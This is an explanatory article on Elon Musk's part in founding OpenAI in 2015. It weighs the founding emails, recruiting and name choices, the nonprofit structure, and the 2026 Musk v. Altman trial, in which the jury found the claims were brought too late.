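# Elon Musk's role in founding OpenAI in December 2015

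## The December 2015 announcement and two accounts of Musk's part in it

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as its first co-chairs. Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Musk sued over the change in 2024. When the case reached a jury in the spring of 2026, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion. Neither side denied that Musk helped found OpenAI, but they disagreed about how large his role was, what the founders promised, and how much of the promised money he paid.

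### What the founders announced

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published the announcement on 11 December 2015, crediting it to themselves and "the OpenAI team". OpenAI was to be a nonprofit research company that would develop AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" (OpenAI, 2015), without needing to earn a financial return. Deep learning, in which a program learns from data instead of following hand-written rules, had recently started to produce the best results in recognising images, translating text and transcribing speech. Brockman and Sutskever thought that such systems might in the extreme case match people on virtually every intellectual task, though nobody could predict when. They thought the benefit or damage to society could be enormous, and wanted a leading research institution to be in place by then, one that would put a good outcome for everyone above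 its own interest.

OpenAI made few practical commitments. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers, blog posts and code, and it would share any patents with the world. Brockman and Sutskever phrased most of the rest as hopes or aims, and they did not say whether the laboratory would remain a nonprofit permanently. That omission mattered a decade later, when Musk asked a court to treat the nonprofit form as binding.

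Two versions of the announcement are in circulation. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted it on the day it came out for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In that version, the founders want AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own site in June 2026, the sentence ends at "as possible", without the limit that "safely" puts on openness.

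The people and donors are the same in both versions:

| Role in the announcement | Names |
|---|---|
| Co-chairs | Sam Altman, Elon Musk |
| Research director | Ilya Sutskever |
| Chief technology officer | Greg Brockman |
| Other founding members | Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Pamela Vagata, Wojciech Zaremba |
| Advisers | Pieter Abbeel, Yoshua Bengio, Alan Kay, Sergey Levine, Vishal Sikka |
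| Donors | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys, YC Research |

Sutskever had been a research scientist at Google, and Brockman came from the payments company Stripe. They and seven others were the nine founding members; the usual count of eleven co-founders adds the two co-chairs. The announcement names Musk and Altman both as co-chairs and as donors.

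The announcement said that the nine donors had together "committed $1 billion", of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. It did not break the sum down by donor. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015), published by Fortune that evening, referred to "the $1 billion donated", as if the donors had already given the money.

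Her headline also used Musk's name to draw readers. Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk* likewise put him ahead of Thiel, and neither headline named Brockman or Sutskever. The headlines are decent evidence that Musk brought the project attention, but poor evidence of who did the work of setting it up, since headline writers favour names that readers already know.

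In 2015 Musk was chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Altman, then 30, ran Y Combinator, an investor in very young startups. The World Economic Forum's *How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?* (2015), a reprinted Quartz article, wrongly calls him Y Combinator's founder. Musk was publicly concerned about AI risk before OpenAI was founded. In October 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. The grant paid for work by outside researchers, so it is not evidence of who thought of building a new laboratory.

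### Musk's account and OpenAI's

Musk says that he supplied the idea, the name, the key recruits and the early money. "Without me, it would not exist," as he has put it. At the trial, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), he told jurors that he had founded the venture and lent it his time, money and reputation. He said he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit company and would not give him a fair share of the equity. (That last grievance sits a little awkwardly beside the complaint that OpenAI should never have pursued profit at all.)

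C. Paul Wazzan, the damages expert for Musk's lawyers, traced $134 billion of value to Musk's $38 million in donations, or roughly $3,500 for every dollar given. That figure makes sense only if everything that came later depended on the early money, as Musk claims. Musk also holds that he donated the money for a specific purpose. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he told the jury, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

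In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that Musk helped to launch the laboratory with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, sat on its board and pledged $1 billion. But OpenAI said the commitment "was never satisfied", and "not even close". According to the filing, Musk demanded control of the enterprise or its absorption into Tesla in 2017 and 2018, and when the other three refused, he quit, predicting that OpenAI would fail without him. In this account, Musk was one of four founders and an important early backer, but the other three went on to build OpenAI.

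Altman testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or surpasses people across most intellectual work. If Altman's recollection is right, a demand by Musk for control went against the original idea, and the charge of betrayal applies to Musk. Altman also told the court that he had once thought very highly of Musk, but later felt Musk had "abandoned us" and had "not come through on his promises".

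The accounts part on three points:

- **Who started the project and recruited its researchers.** Musk claims the idea and the decisive recruits. OpenAI's leaders describe a joint effort in which he was one of four principals.
- **What the founders meant by a nonprofit making open and safe AI.** Musk treats the nonprofit form as a condition of his gifts. Altman and OpenAI argued at trial that nobody had promised to keep it forever, and that Musk knew as much.
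- **How much Musk gave.** Musk presents the $38 million as the money that made OpenAI possible, while OpenAI sets it against a pledge of $1 billion.

OpenAI's lawyers attributed the whole $1 billion to Musk, whereas OpenAI's 2015 announcement had credited it to nine donors jointly. The announcement gives no figure for Musk alone, so readers cannot tell from it which description is fairer.

### The lawsuit and the verdict

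Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case, and filed a new one, *Musk v. Altman*, in federal court on 5 August 2024. The defendants were OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and later also Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor. The central claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated property for a stated charitable purpose, so the claim depended on what Musk and the others had said and written when he gave the money.

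In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. She wrote in the order that whether anyone had created a charitable trust "remains a toss-up", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. But she offered an early trial because she thought the public interest was strong enough to justify one, Fortune (2025) reported. That October OpenAI (2025) asked her to decide four of the claims, including the charitable-trust claim, in its favour without a trial. She declined in January 2026 and again described the evidence as unclear, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

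Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, just before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Those claims probably depended most directly on whether Altman and Brockman had deceived him to get his money. His claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep) went forward against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, as did a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

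The trial began in Oakland on 27 April. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that jurors heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days and received hundreds of exhibits. On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have ruled differently, but she immediately adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

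Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so his August 2024 suit could reach back only to about August 2021. His lawyers argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until 2023, when a $10 billion Microsoft investment led OpenAI to remove its caps on investors' profits. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. The jurors sided with OpenAI on timing. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published, shows that they answered only the questions about the time limit.

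Both sides have since overstated this result. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called the decision "substantive" and told reporters the jury had found that Musk's stories were "not facts". The jurors did reject Musk's timeline, which is a substantive finding, but they made no finding about who founded OpenAI or on what terms. OpenAI goes further on its web page about the dispute, saying the jury found against Musk after "carefully weighing all the evidence", although the jury did not get past the first question on the verdict form. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and then declared, in a post reproduced in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity. No court has found that they did, or decided what the founders promised one another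 in 2015.

It may stay that way. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but no ruling from that court had appeared by early December 2026. In November, OpenAI's web page mentioned "a verdict that the court has affirmed", which may refer only to the trial judge's adoption of the finding in May. Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers hinted at this difficulty when she said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury. An appeal also faces a procedural obstacle, because the trial covered only three of Musk's dozens of claims, and his lead lawyer, Steven Molo, expected to need the court's approval to appeal before it resolved the rest. The unresolved claims include an antitrust claim about how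 OpenAI and Microsoft raised money (SFist, 2026).

### Where the evidence comes from

The lawsuit produced an unusually full set of documents on the founding. OpenAI published a first batch of emails in March 2024, days after Musk's original suit, and more that December. Between those releases, Musk's lawyers attached other emails to a court filing. The trial added sworn testimony from Musk, Altman and Brockman, and exhibits that included founding emails from 2015.

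Each side chose which emails to publish, so a message that looks decisive alone may read differently beside an omitted reply. The two selections are more trustworthy where they overlap. Pretrial disclosure and cross-examination corrected some of this selectivity, but lawyers pick exhibits to win claims, and the claims in this case were mostly about events after 2015. The emails also leave out anything the founders settled in person or by phone.

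The testimony is weak for a different reason. Witnesses were describing conversations more than ten years old, after two years of litigation, and the main witnesses had a great deal at stake. Brockman disclosed at trial that his share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Musk owns a competitor, xAI, which he started in 2023. Gonzalez Rogers said in the trial's second week that the case, like many others, depended on "who the jurors are going to believe". Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), which quoted her, reported that no contract, text message or other document had yet settled the matter.

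Lawyers on both sides focused their closing arguments on credibility. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), Molo told jurors that the defendants could not win unless they believed Altman. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, replied that every important witness and all the documents backed Altman, and that nobody and nothing backed Musk. She exaggerated about the documents. Molo had confronted Brockman with Brockman's own journal from OpenAI's early days, in which he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. A private note like this deserves more weight than anything its writer said on the stand years later. But it concerns the later struggle over control, and the closest equivalent for the founding is what Musk, Altman and the others wrote to each other in 2015.

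## Who started the project and recruited its researchers

In the published emails, Altman is the first to propose the laboratory. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so he wanted someone other than Google to develop it first. He asked whether Y Combinator (YC) should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, who would earn startup-like pay while "some sort of nonprofit" held the technology for the world. Musk's whole reply was "Probably worth a conversation", according to the court copy reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

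A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent Musk a plan in five numbered points. He wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building in Mountain View, and he set out how a small board might govern the technology. In the fourth point, he asked whether Musk would do anything besides help govern, and suggested he visit about once a month to talk to the researchers. Even if Musk had no time, Altman wrote, his public support "would still probably be really helpful for recruiting". Musk answered that night with "Agree on all", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*.

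So Altman wrote the plan, and Musk was the person he most wanted to sign up to it. The emails are weaker evidence of whose idea it was. Altman's fifth point mentions "the regulation letter" without explaining it and offers to leave Musk off as a signatory, so the two men were evidently already discussing AI. Fortune (2026) says they spent weeks discussing their fears about who would control AI. Musk may also have shaped the June plan in the conversation he had suggested in May.

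At the trial, Musk traced OpenAI to an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page over whether humanity's survival should come before AI's. He told jurors that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His account is a good explanation of why he wanted a rival to Google, but neither it nor any of the published emails shows that he proposed building one before Altman did.

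### The dinner in Menlo Park

Brockman came to the project through Altman. He was leaving Stripe in 2015, and had been running a weekly reading group there on AI safety and AI's long-term future. Patrick Collison, one of Stripe's founders, sent him to see Altman, apparently hoping Altman would talk him into staying. Brockman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that three minutes into the meeting, Altman had decided Brockman was leaving and asked what he would do next. Brockman said he was thinking about something in AI, and Altman said he was too.

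In August the two of them joined Musk, Sutskever and a handful of others for dinner in Menlo Park. Sutskever later said in a University of Toronto interview that the restaurant was on Sand Hill Road, but he could not remember which one it was (Haikara, *This U of T alum is leading AI research*). Brockman testified that Musk arrived an hour late and that Altman drove him home afterwards (Lopatto and Lawler, The Verge, 2026).

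Brockman had described the same evening years before the lawsuit, in a blog post about his job at OpenAI. Everyone came with ideas of their own, he wrote, but Musk and Altman had a "crisp vision" of a project that would build safe AI for humanity's benefit. Afterward, he wrote, "Sam and I started rallying a team". This is probably the fairest short account of the founding by anyone who was there. Brockman had some reason to be generous to a co-chair and major donor, but he was not trying to win a court case, and he credited Musk and Altman equally with the vision while crediting Altman and himself with the recruiting.

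### Freemind, Axon and OpenAI

Musk became much more involved in November. On the 20th Altman was still calling the project "YC AI", and Musk objected that this sounded like a subsidiary of YC. Musk then spoke to Brockman by phone, and on 22 November Brockman sent him a draft of the launch announcement. Brockman added that he, Altman and Sutskever were looking for a new name and would welcome suggestions.

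Musk suggested the name "Freemind". He told Altman in an email that it conveyed digital intelligence "freely available to all", the opposite of what he thought DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, was doing. The email appears in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's list of trial exhibits for The Verge. Altman suggested "Axon" or something connected with the mathematician Alan Turing. He also wrote that he was quickly leaning toward Freemind, according to Digital Today. Musk thought a Turing name might work if it wasn't too ominous, but he wanted to avoid referring to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because he thought it sounded too much like replacing humans.

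By 8 December the founders had settled on the name "OpenAI", which appears in the articles of incorporation filed that day and in Musk's draft of the announcement. Musk says he came up with it. None of the exhibits Field lists shows who did, and the founders may have agreed on it by phone. The name "Freemind" gives Musk's claim some support, since "free" and "open" express much the same idea. But at least three other people were trying out names in those weeks, so his claim is possible but unproven.

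The Freemind email is better evidence of how far Musk's commitment had grown. In June Altman had asked him to visit monthly. Now Musk offered whatever time would be useful, even if that left less for SpaceX and Tesla, and "insane amounts of real world sensor data" from Tesla's cars. He wrote that he would have to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement", because he couldn't be lukewarm about something he considered perhaps the biggest near-term threat to human existence. He also told Altman he was "super impressed with everyone so far", which suggests he had been speaking to some of the recruits as well as Brockman.

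### Getting Sutskever out of Google

Brockman wrote that after the dinner the group still lacked "an AI technical visionary". Sutskever was an obvious candidate. As a doctoral student in Toronto, he had worked with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton on an image-recognition program that far outperformed every earlier one. Google bought the company the three had formed, and by 2015 Sutskever was at Google Brain, a research group separate from DeepMind.

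Altman says he "stalked" Sutskever at a conference, caught him in a hallway and pitched the idea, and they agreed to have dinner, according to Fortune (2025). This may have been the Menlo Park dinner or an earlier one. If Altman's memory is accurate, Musk did not bring Sutskever into the project alone.

By 20 November Altman was planning to put Sutskever on the board with himself and Musk, though Sutskever had not firmly agreed even to leave Google. Sutskever told Haikara that it was "an extremely difficult decision" because he was very happy at Google Brain and would have been "taking no risk by staying". According to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), he testified in May 2026 that Google had also offered to pay him $6 million. In an email from early 2016, Brockman, worried about losing another recruit to Google, referred to "the numbers they threw at Ilya", which supports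 the scale of the offer but not the exact sum.

Besides money, Sutskever worried about working with Musk. In texts to Brockman that Lopatto and Lawler quoted from the trial, he wrote that Musk might spend half a day a week with them and that the work "can become very stressful". He thought this would be hard to stop because Musk would be "bankrolling it". Musk's involvement was therefore partly a reason for Sutskever to hesitate, which complicates Musk's account of having won Sutskever over.

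Musk told the jury that he played a central role in the recruitment. Brockman gave a different account, testifying that Sutskever would commit to leaving Google and then waver, and that the two of them talked it over several times. As the launch approached, Brockman pressed him once more, and Sutskever agreed by text message at the last minute, according to Local News Matters.

The emails of 11 December, the day of the launch, fit Brockman's version fairly well:

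| Time (Pacific) | What Altman and Musk wrote |
|---|---|
| 11:30 am | Altman warns that DeepMind is about to make everyone large counteroffers |
| Before 12:15 pm | Musk asks whether Sutskever has "come back with a solid yes", and offers to call anyone who is uncertain |
| 12:15 pm | Altman answers "yes committed committed", and says that Sutskever has just given his word |
| 12:32 pm | Musk replies "awesome" |
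| 12:35 pm | Altman says the news will go out at 1:30 |

Sutskever gave his final word little more than an hour before the planned announcement, and Musk heard about it from Altman. Musk almost certainly did not secure the agreement himself. Altman didn't say who had received Sutskever's promise, so he could easily have been passing on Brockman's text.

Musk may have called Sutskever in the weeks before. He offered to call undecided recruits "personally too", and "too" could mean that he had already called Sutskever or, equally, that he would call as well as Altman. Such calls would have left no emails, and a personal appeal from Musk could well have influenced Sutskever, who kept changing his mind. Fortune (2023) stated flatly that Musk persuaded Sutskever to join instead of staying at Google, but that article came out before the sworn testimony, and the emails do not support so simple an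 account. Altman, Brockman and Musk all seem to have tried to persuade Sutskever, and Brockman has the best-supported claim to having finally convinced him.

Musk has also said that hiring Sutskever ended his friendship with Page. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) puts the break earlier. It reports that the two men stopped speaking soon after arguing about AI at a party that summer, and that Musk dined with Altman and the researchers a few weeks later. Sutskever did not commit until December. On this chronology, the hire could have ended a friendship that was already failing, but it can't have caused the initial break.

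### Offers, counteroffers and a raise

Brockman did much of the ordinary recruiting. By 22 November he was sending candidates a standard email and had a template for offer letters, with a salary of $175,000. He sent both to Musk, who approved the letter. YC had planned to add some of its own stock to the salaries, but Musk preferred a cash bonus that employees could exchange for stock in YC or possibly SpaceX.

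They also discussed how to pitch the announcement. Brockman thought it should appeal above all to the research community, or at least to the part of it they wanted to hire. Musk wanted to aim it a bit more at the general public, with a longer version for recruits. By 8 December he was telling Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent" and that he wasn't sure Brockman "totally gets that", though Brockman had said much the same to Musk two weeks before. Musk's draft admitted that the pay would be low compared with other offers.

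On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the annual machine-learning conference, and would make counteroffers the next day to try to kill OpenAI. He asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In the published thread, Musk did not answer and asked about Sutskever instead. The raise went ahead the day after the launch, at $100,000 each, and in return the founders asked the researchers to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers. It is unclear how many counteroffers DeepMind made.

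Brockman set out the resulting terms in an email to Musk on 21 February 2016. Members of the founding team now earned $275,000 and received 0.25% of YC's stock, worth roughly $260,000 at the discounted rate he was using. He also listed what competitors had offered. "John", evidently John Schulman, had an offer from DeepMind of $250,000 a year in total and thought he could easily get $300,000. "Wojciech", evidently Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. Zaremba gave up far more money than Schulman, whose salary after the raise was higher than DeepMind's first offer. Appeals to the mission must therefore have mattered more for some recruits than for others.

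On the afternoon of the launch, Musk wrote to the new team that recruitment was their most important consideration and offered to help with it. He advised them to look for brilliant people who hadn't finished their degrees and hire them before they achieved a breakthrough. In a February 2016 email, which OpenAI has published, he urged the founders to "redouble our efforts to seek out the best people in the world". When Brockman asked for guidance on salaries two days later, Musk told him to go higher, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind."

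### Would OpenAI exist without Musk?

Musk's claim that "Without me, it would not exist" can mean several things, some better supported than others. If it means that he started the project, the emails suggest that Altman has the stronger claim, since he made the proposal and wrote the first plan. But Musk was part of the discussion from the beginning, and by August Brockman saw the vision as belonging to both men. Musk seems to have been more modest on the stand. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) paraphrases him as recalling that he "helped" Altman, Brockman and Sutskever found OpenAI as a "counterpoint" to Google.

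Musk has a much stronger claim to credit for making OpenAI credible. A new laboratory with no products was asking researchers to turn down Google and Facebook. Altman had seen as early as June that Musk's public backing would help with recruiting, and Musk's money made the salaries more believable. Musk's reputation also helped OpenAI get equipment. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for an early unit of a new supercomputer, and Huang promised OpenAI one of the first.

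Other people did most of the daily work. Brockman testified that Altman was around much more often than Musk in the early days. According to the episode notes for Farnam Street's podcast interview *Greg Brockman*, Brockman has also described an early team retreat in Napa as the source of the three-step technical plan that OpenAI followed for a decade. Brockman's exchange with Musk about salaries in February 2016 is a good example of how they divided the work. Musk set the level of ambition, and Brockman replied that he would settle the specifics with Altman, then asked whether Musk wanted to be kept informed.

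It is harder to say whether the laboratory would have appeared without Musk. Altman had a building, a plan and the backing of an investment firm before Musk had agreed to anything, and Brockman was already looking for something to do in AI. Some kind of YC laboratory seems likely, but it might well have been smaller, and it might not have recruited Sutskever, who left Google despite his worries about Musk. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk and Altman that the nonprofit had succeeded "because both you and Sam were in it". They were pleading with both men to keep working with them, so some of this is flattery. But if they were right, Altman could say "without me, it would not exist" as fairly as Musk could.

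Brockman understated Musk's role at the trial. His long account of the founding involved Musk only tangentially, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), and he objected when Musk's lawyer suggested that Musk's money had been key. Lopatto found the objection absurd, which seems fair. In texts about the stress of working with Musk, Sutskever took it for granted that Musk would pay for the laboratory.

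## Why OpenAI was a nonprofit, and what "open" and "safe" meant

OpenAI's founders were afraid that Google would build AGI first and control it alone. Google had paid a reported $400 million to $650 million for DeepMind in 2014, and Musk distrusted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Before the founding, Musk had a dinner with Hassabis that he called "extremely alarming" in an email to Brockman and Sutskever, according to The Verge's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*. Brockman testified that at a dinner about AI with Altman and Musk, the first thing he remembered Musk asking was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

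These stories are good evidence of how worried Musk was, but poor evidence about Hassabis. Nando de Freitas, who had reported to Hassabis at DeepMind, called most of what the founders wrote about the laboratory in their emails "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). De Freitas was defending former colleagues, but the founders were competing with DeepMind for staff and had their own reasons to think badly of it.

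Musk told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). By Musk's account, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, Musk thought he was ignoring the risks, and Page accused him of favouring humans over future digital life-forms.

Musk dated the quarrel with Page to 2015, and a New York Times account puts it at a party that summer, but Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates it to 2013. Altman proposed the laboratory in May 2015, so a quarrel that summer can't have prompted his proposal, though it may help explain why Musk was so much more committed by November. A quarrel in 2013 could have shaped Musk's thinking long before Altman wrote to him. Musk and Page may well have had the argument more than once, since Musk has also described staying at Page's house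 and talking about AI safety late into the night.

The founders' answer to Google was to spread AI widely, since nobody could restrain a company that had by far the most capable AI. Brockman wrote to Musk in March 2016 that many AI systems with "about the same capabilities" "could keep any one bad actor in check", though he added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. The next month, Musk replied to a New York Times query that AI's power should be widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person. "That is why ..." he wrote. Altman still treated this as common ground in February 2023, when he texted Musk that neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to "unilateral control over AGI" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026).

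Altman's plan of 24 June 2015 was to "create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. But a laboratory that succeeded would, at least for a while, hold the kind of power its founders feared in Google's hands. How that power was used would depend on who governed the laboratory and what they chose to share.

### From a governing group of five to an independent charity

In the June plan, Altman proposed a governing group of five: himself, Musk, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". The five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. The person running the research team would probably not be in the group. Altman also wanted the researchers' financial rewards to be unrelated to what they built, which he thought would remove some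 of the conflict between money and the mission. Musk agreed to all of this, but Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz were not among the people named in December.

By October, Altman had a narrower proposal, a "Safety Board" that would start with him and Musk as its first two members and perhaps add three others over the following year. It would be the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, so the researchers could not release such work on their own. Musk answered, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical." He did not want to fund something that turned out to be going in the wrong direction. Field dates this exchange only to the month.

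On 20 November, Altman emailed Musk the plan for "YC AI", which he called a Delaware nonprofit with its own board, although The Verge (2024) describes the project at this stage as a laboratory inside YC's nonprofit research division. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would be the first directors and would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and the researchers' contracts would refer to that rule. The plan no longer included a separate Safety Board and gave its job to the directors.

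Musk replied at 12:29 pm that he wanted the laboratory to be independent of YC and that the structure "doesn't seem optimal". He wrote that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

In another November email, probably a later one, Musk instead suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a tax-exempt charity, devoted to "strong AI distributed widely to humanity". It would still aim to earn more than it spent at some point, but any surplus would go into its reserves. Field gives no day for this message either, but Musk began it by praising a "great call with Greg", and Brockman wrote to him on 22 November to follow up a call they had just had. The email therefore probably dates from that day or soon after.

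OpenAI published the 20 November exchange as evidence that Musk questioned the nonprofit form from the beginning. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Brockman testified at the trial that Musk had said a nonprofit alone would not work. In the email, Musk objected more mildly that combining YC stock with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives", which is a complaint about how Altman meant to pay people. Musk may have been blunter on the phone.

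Musk told the jury that "everyone agreed that this was going to be a charity". His own proposal for a 501(c)(3) supports him well on that point and is close to what the founders set up on 8 December. But he did not write that OpenAI must always remain a charity or could never own a company. His lawyer, Steven Molo, conceded in his closing argument that Musk had not opposed a for-profit subsidiary that supported the nonprofit. Musk himself testified that a for-profit arm "in service to the non-profit" would break no promise. The C corp email therefore damages his case less than OpenAI suggests, though it would badly hurt a claim that he had insisted all along on a nonprofit and nothing else.

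It is less clear whether anyone promised Musk that the arrangement would last. Brockman testified that he had never made such a commitment or seen anyone at OpenAI make one. In January 2026, however, New India Abroad reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers saw "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure. She was deciding only whether a jury should hear the case, and the jury never decided whether anyone had given them.

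Musk was content to present OpenAI as a nonprofit in its first months. When he asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang for a supercomputer in April 2016, he described OpenAI as a nonprofit with "the goal of developing safe AGI". By December 2016 he was telling associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making it a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". OpenAI can fairly cite that remark as evidence that he was only weakly attached to the nonprofit form, though "in hindsight" also suggests that he had accepted it at the time.

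### What the co-chairs could do

The founders named Musk and Altman as co-chairs in their announcement, reprinted by Conn, but did not describe their powers. In its request for judgment without a trial, OpenAI (2025) described Musk as a director and a member of the nonprofit until he resigned from the board in February 2018. In American nonprofits that have members, the members typically elect the directors. Neither position would have allowed Musk to run OpenAI alone.

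The plans made before the launch support the same conclusion. Either member of the two-person Safety Board might have been able to block a release, depending on the voting rule. On the three-person board of 20 November, Altman and Sutskever could have outvoted Musk. Field's list of exhibits includes no bylaws, so it is unclear whether the rule about dangerous technology ever took effect.

Musk had more influence than one vote would have given him, because he was the main donor and the best-known founder. Brockman checked with him before answering a Wired fact-checker in March 2016. That September, Altman sent him draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing for $10 million and OpenAI would promote Microsoft's cloud services. Musk replied that the terms made him feel "nauseous". He preferred that Microsoft donate spare computing time, with both sides free to leave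 at any time. Altman answered that he had reacted the same way to the section on promotion. One would expect a powerful co-chair to behave this way, but Musk's influence depended on the others wanting to please him.

### The drafts of 8 December

Musk and Altman worked on the opening of the announcement three days before the launch. Musk sent his version at 9:29 am and Altman sent a revision about an hour later. Both began with the aim of advancing digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, which survived into the published text. The other changes were small, but some of them affected what OpenAI was undertaking to do:

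| Subject | Musk's draft | Altman's draft | Published on 11 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial returns | No "obligation" to generate them | The same | No "need" to generate them |
| Spreading AI | "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible" | "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible" | AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
| Concentrated power | Power should be "not overly concentrated" | AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few" | Not mentioned in the opening |
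| Safety | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "safely" |
| Warning to recruits | The pay is low | The pay is low | The work is difficult |

In both drafts, OpenAI itself would spread the technology. The published opening instead expressed a belief about how AI should be distributed, with a limit for safety. It is unclear who added "safely". Musk and Altman had each discussed AI's dangers at length by then, so the word's absence from their drafts probably reflects what they thought would attract recruits.

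Field concludes that Musk "largely drafted" the mission. Musk has the best-documented claim to the wording, and Altman kept most of his phrases. But Brockman had sent Musk an early version of the whole announcement on 22 November, so some of the language may have been Brockman's. The idea of using AI for individual empowerment was already in Altman's June plan.

The founders did not use the words "open source" anywhere in the announcement, even in the lines about publishing and patents, but some readers thought they meant it. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) had a heading that day about "open-sourcing AI development to prevent an AI superpower takeover", and the founders' interviews over the next few weeks encouraged this impression.

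### Open source "when applicable"

The founders made a firmer commitment in the certificate of incorporation, which created OpenAI as a legal entity in December 2015. They wrote that its specific purpose was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", that the technology would benefit the public, and that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

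OpenAI amended the certificate in April 2020, two years after Musk left the board. Its stated purpose became ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The amendment also removed the reference to open source, and OpenAI would now "seek to distribute" the technology for the public benefit when applicable.

Accounts of the trial have confused the two versions. Field quotes the later wording as that of the articles filed on 8 December 2015, perhaps because the exhibit was a restated copy. KTVU's summary of the closing arguments dates the amendment to 2022. OpenAI quoted both versions in its court filing, with the dates given here. The filing is especially credible on this point because the original wording helped Musk, so OpenAI's lawyers had no reason to invent it.

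Still, the original commitment was loose. OpenAI had only to "seek" to open source its technology "when applicable", a phrase the quoted passage doesn't define. The board could have withheld a dangerous system without breaking the commitment, but the founders don't seem to have written down whether it could also withhold one that was merely valuable.

### The objection from DeepMind

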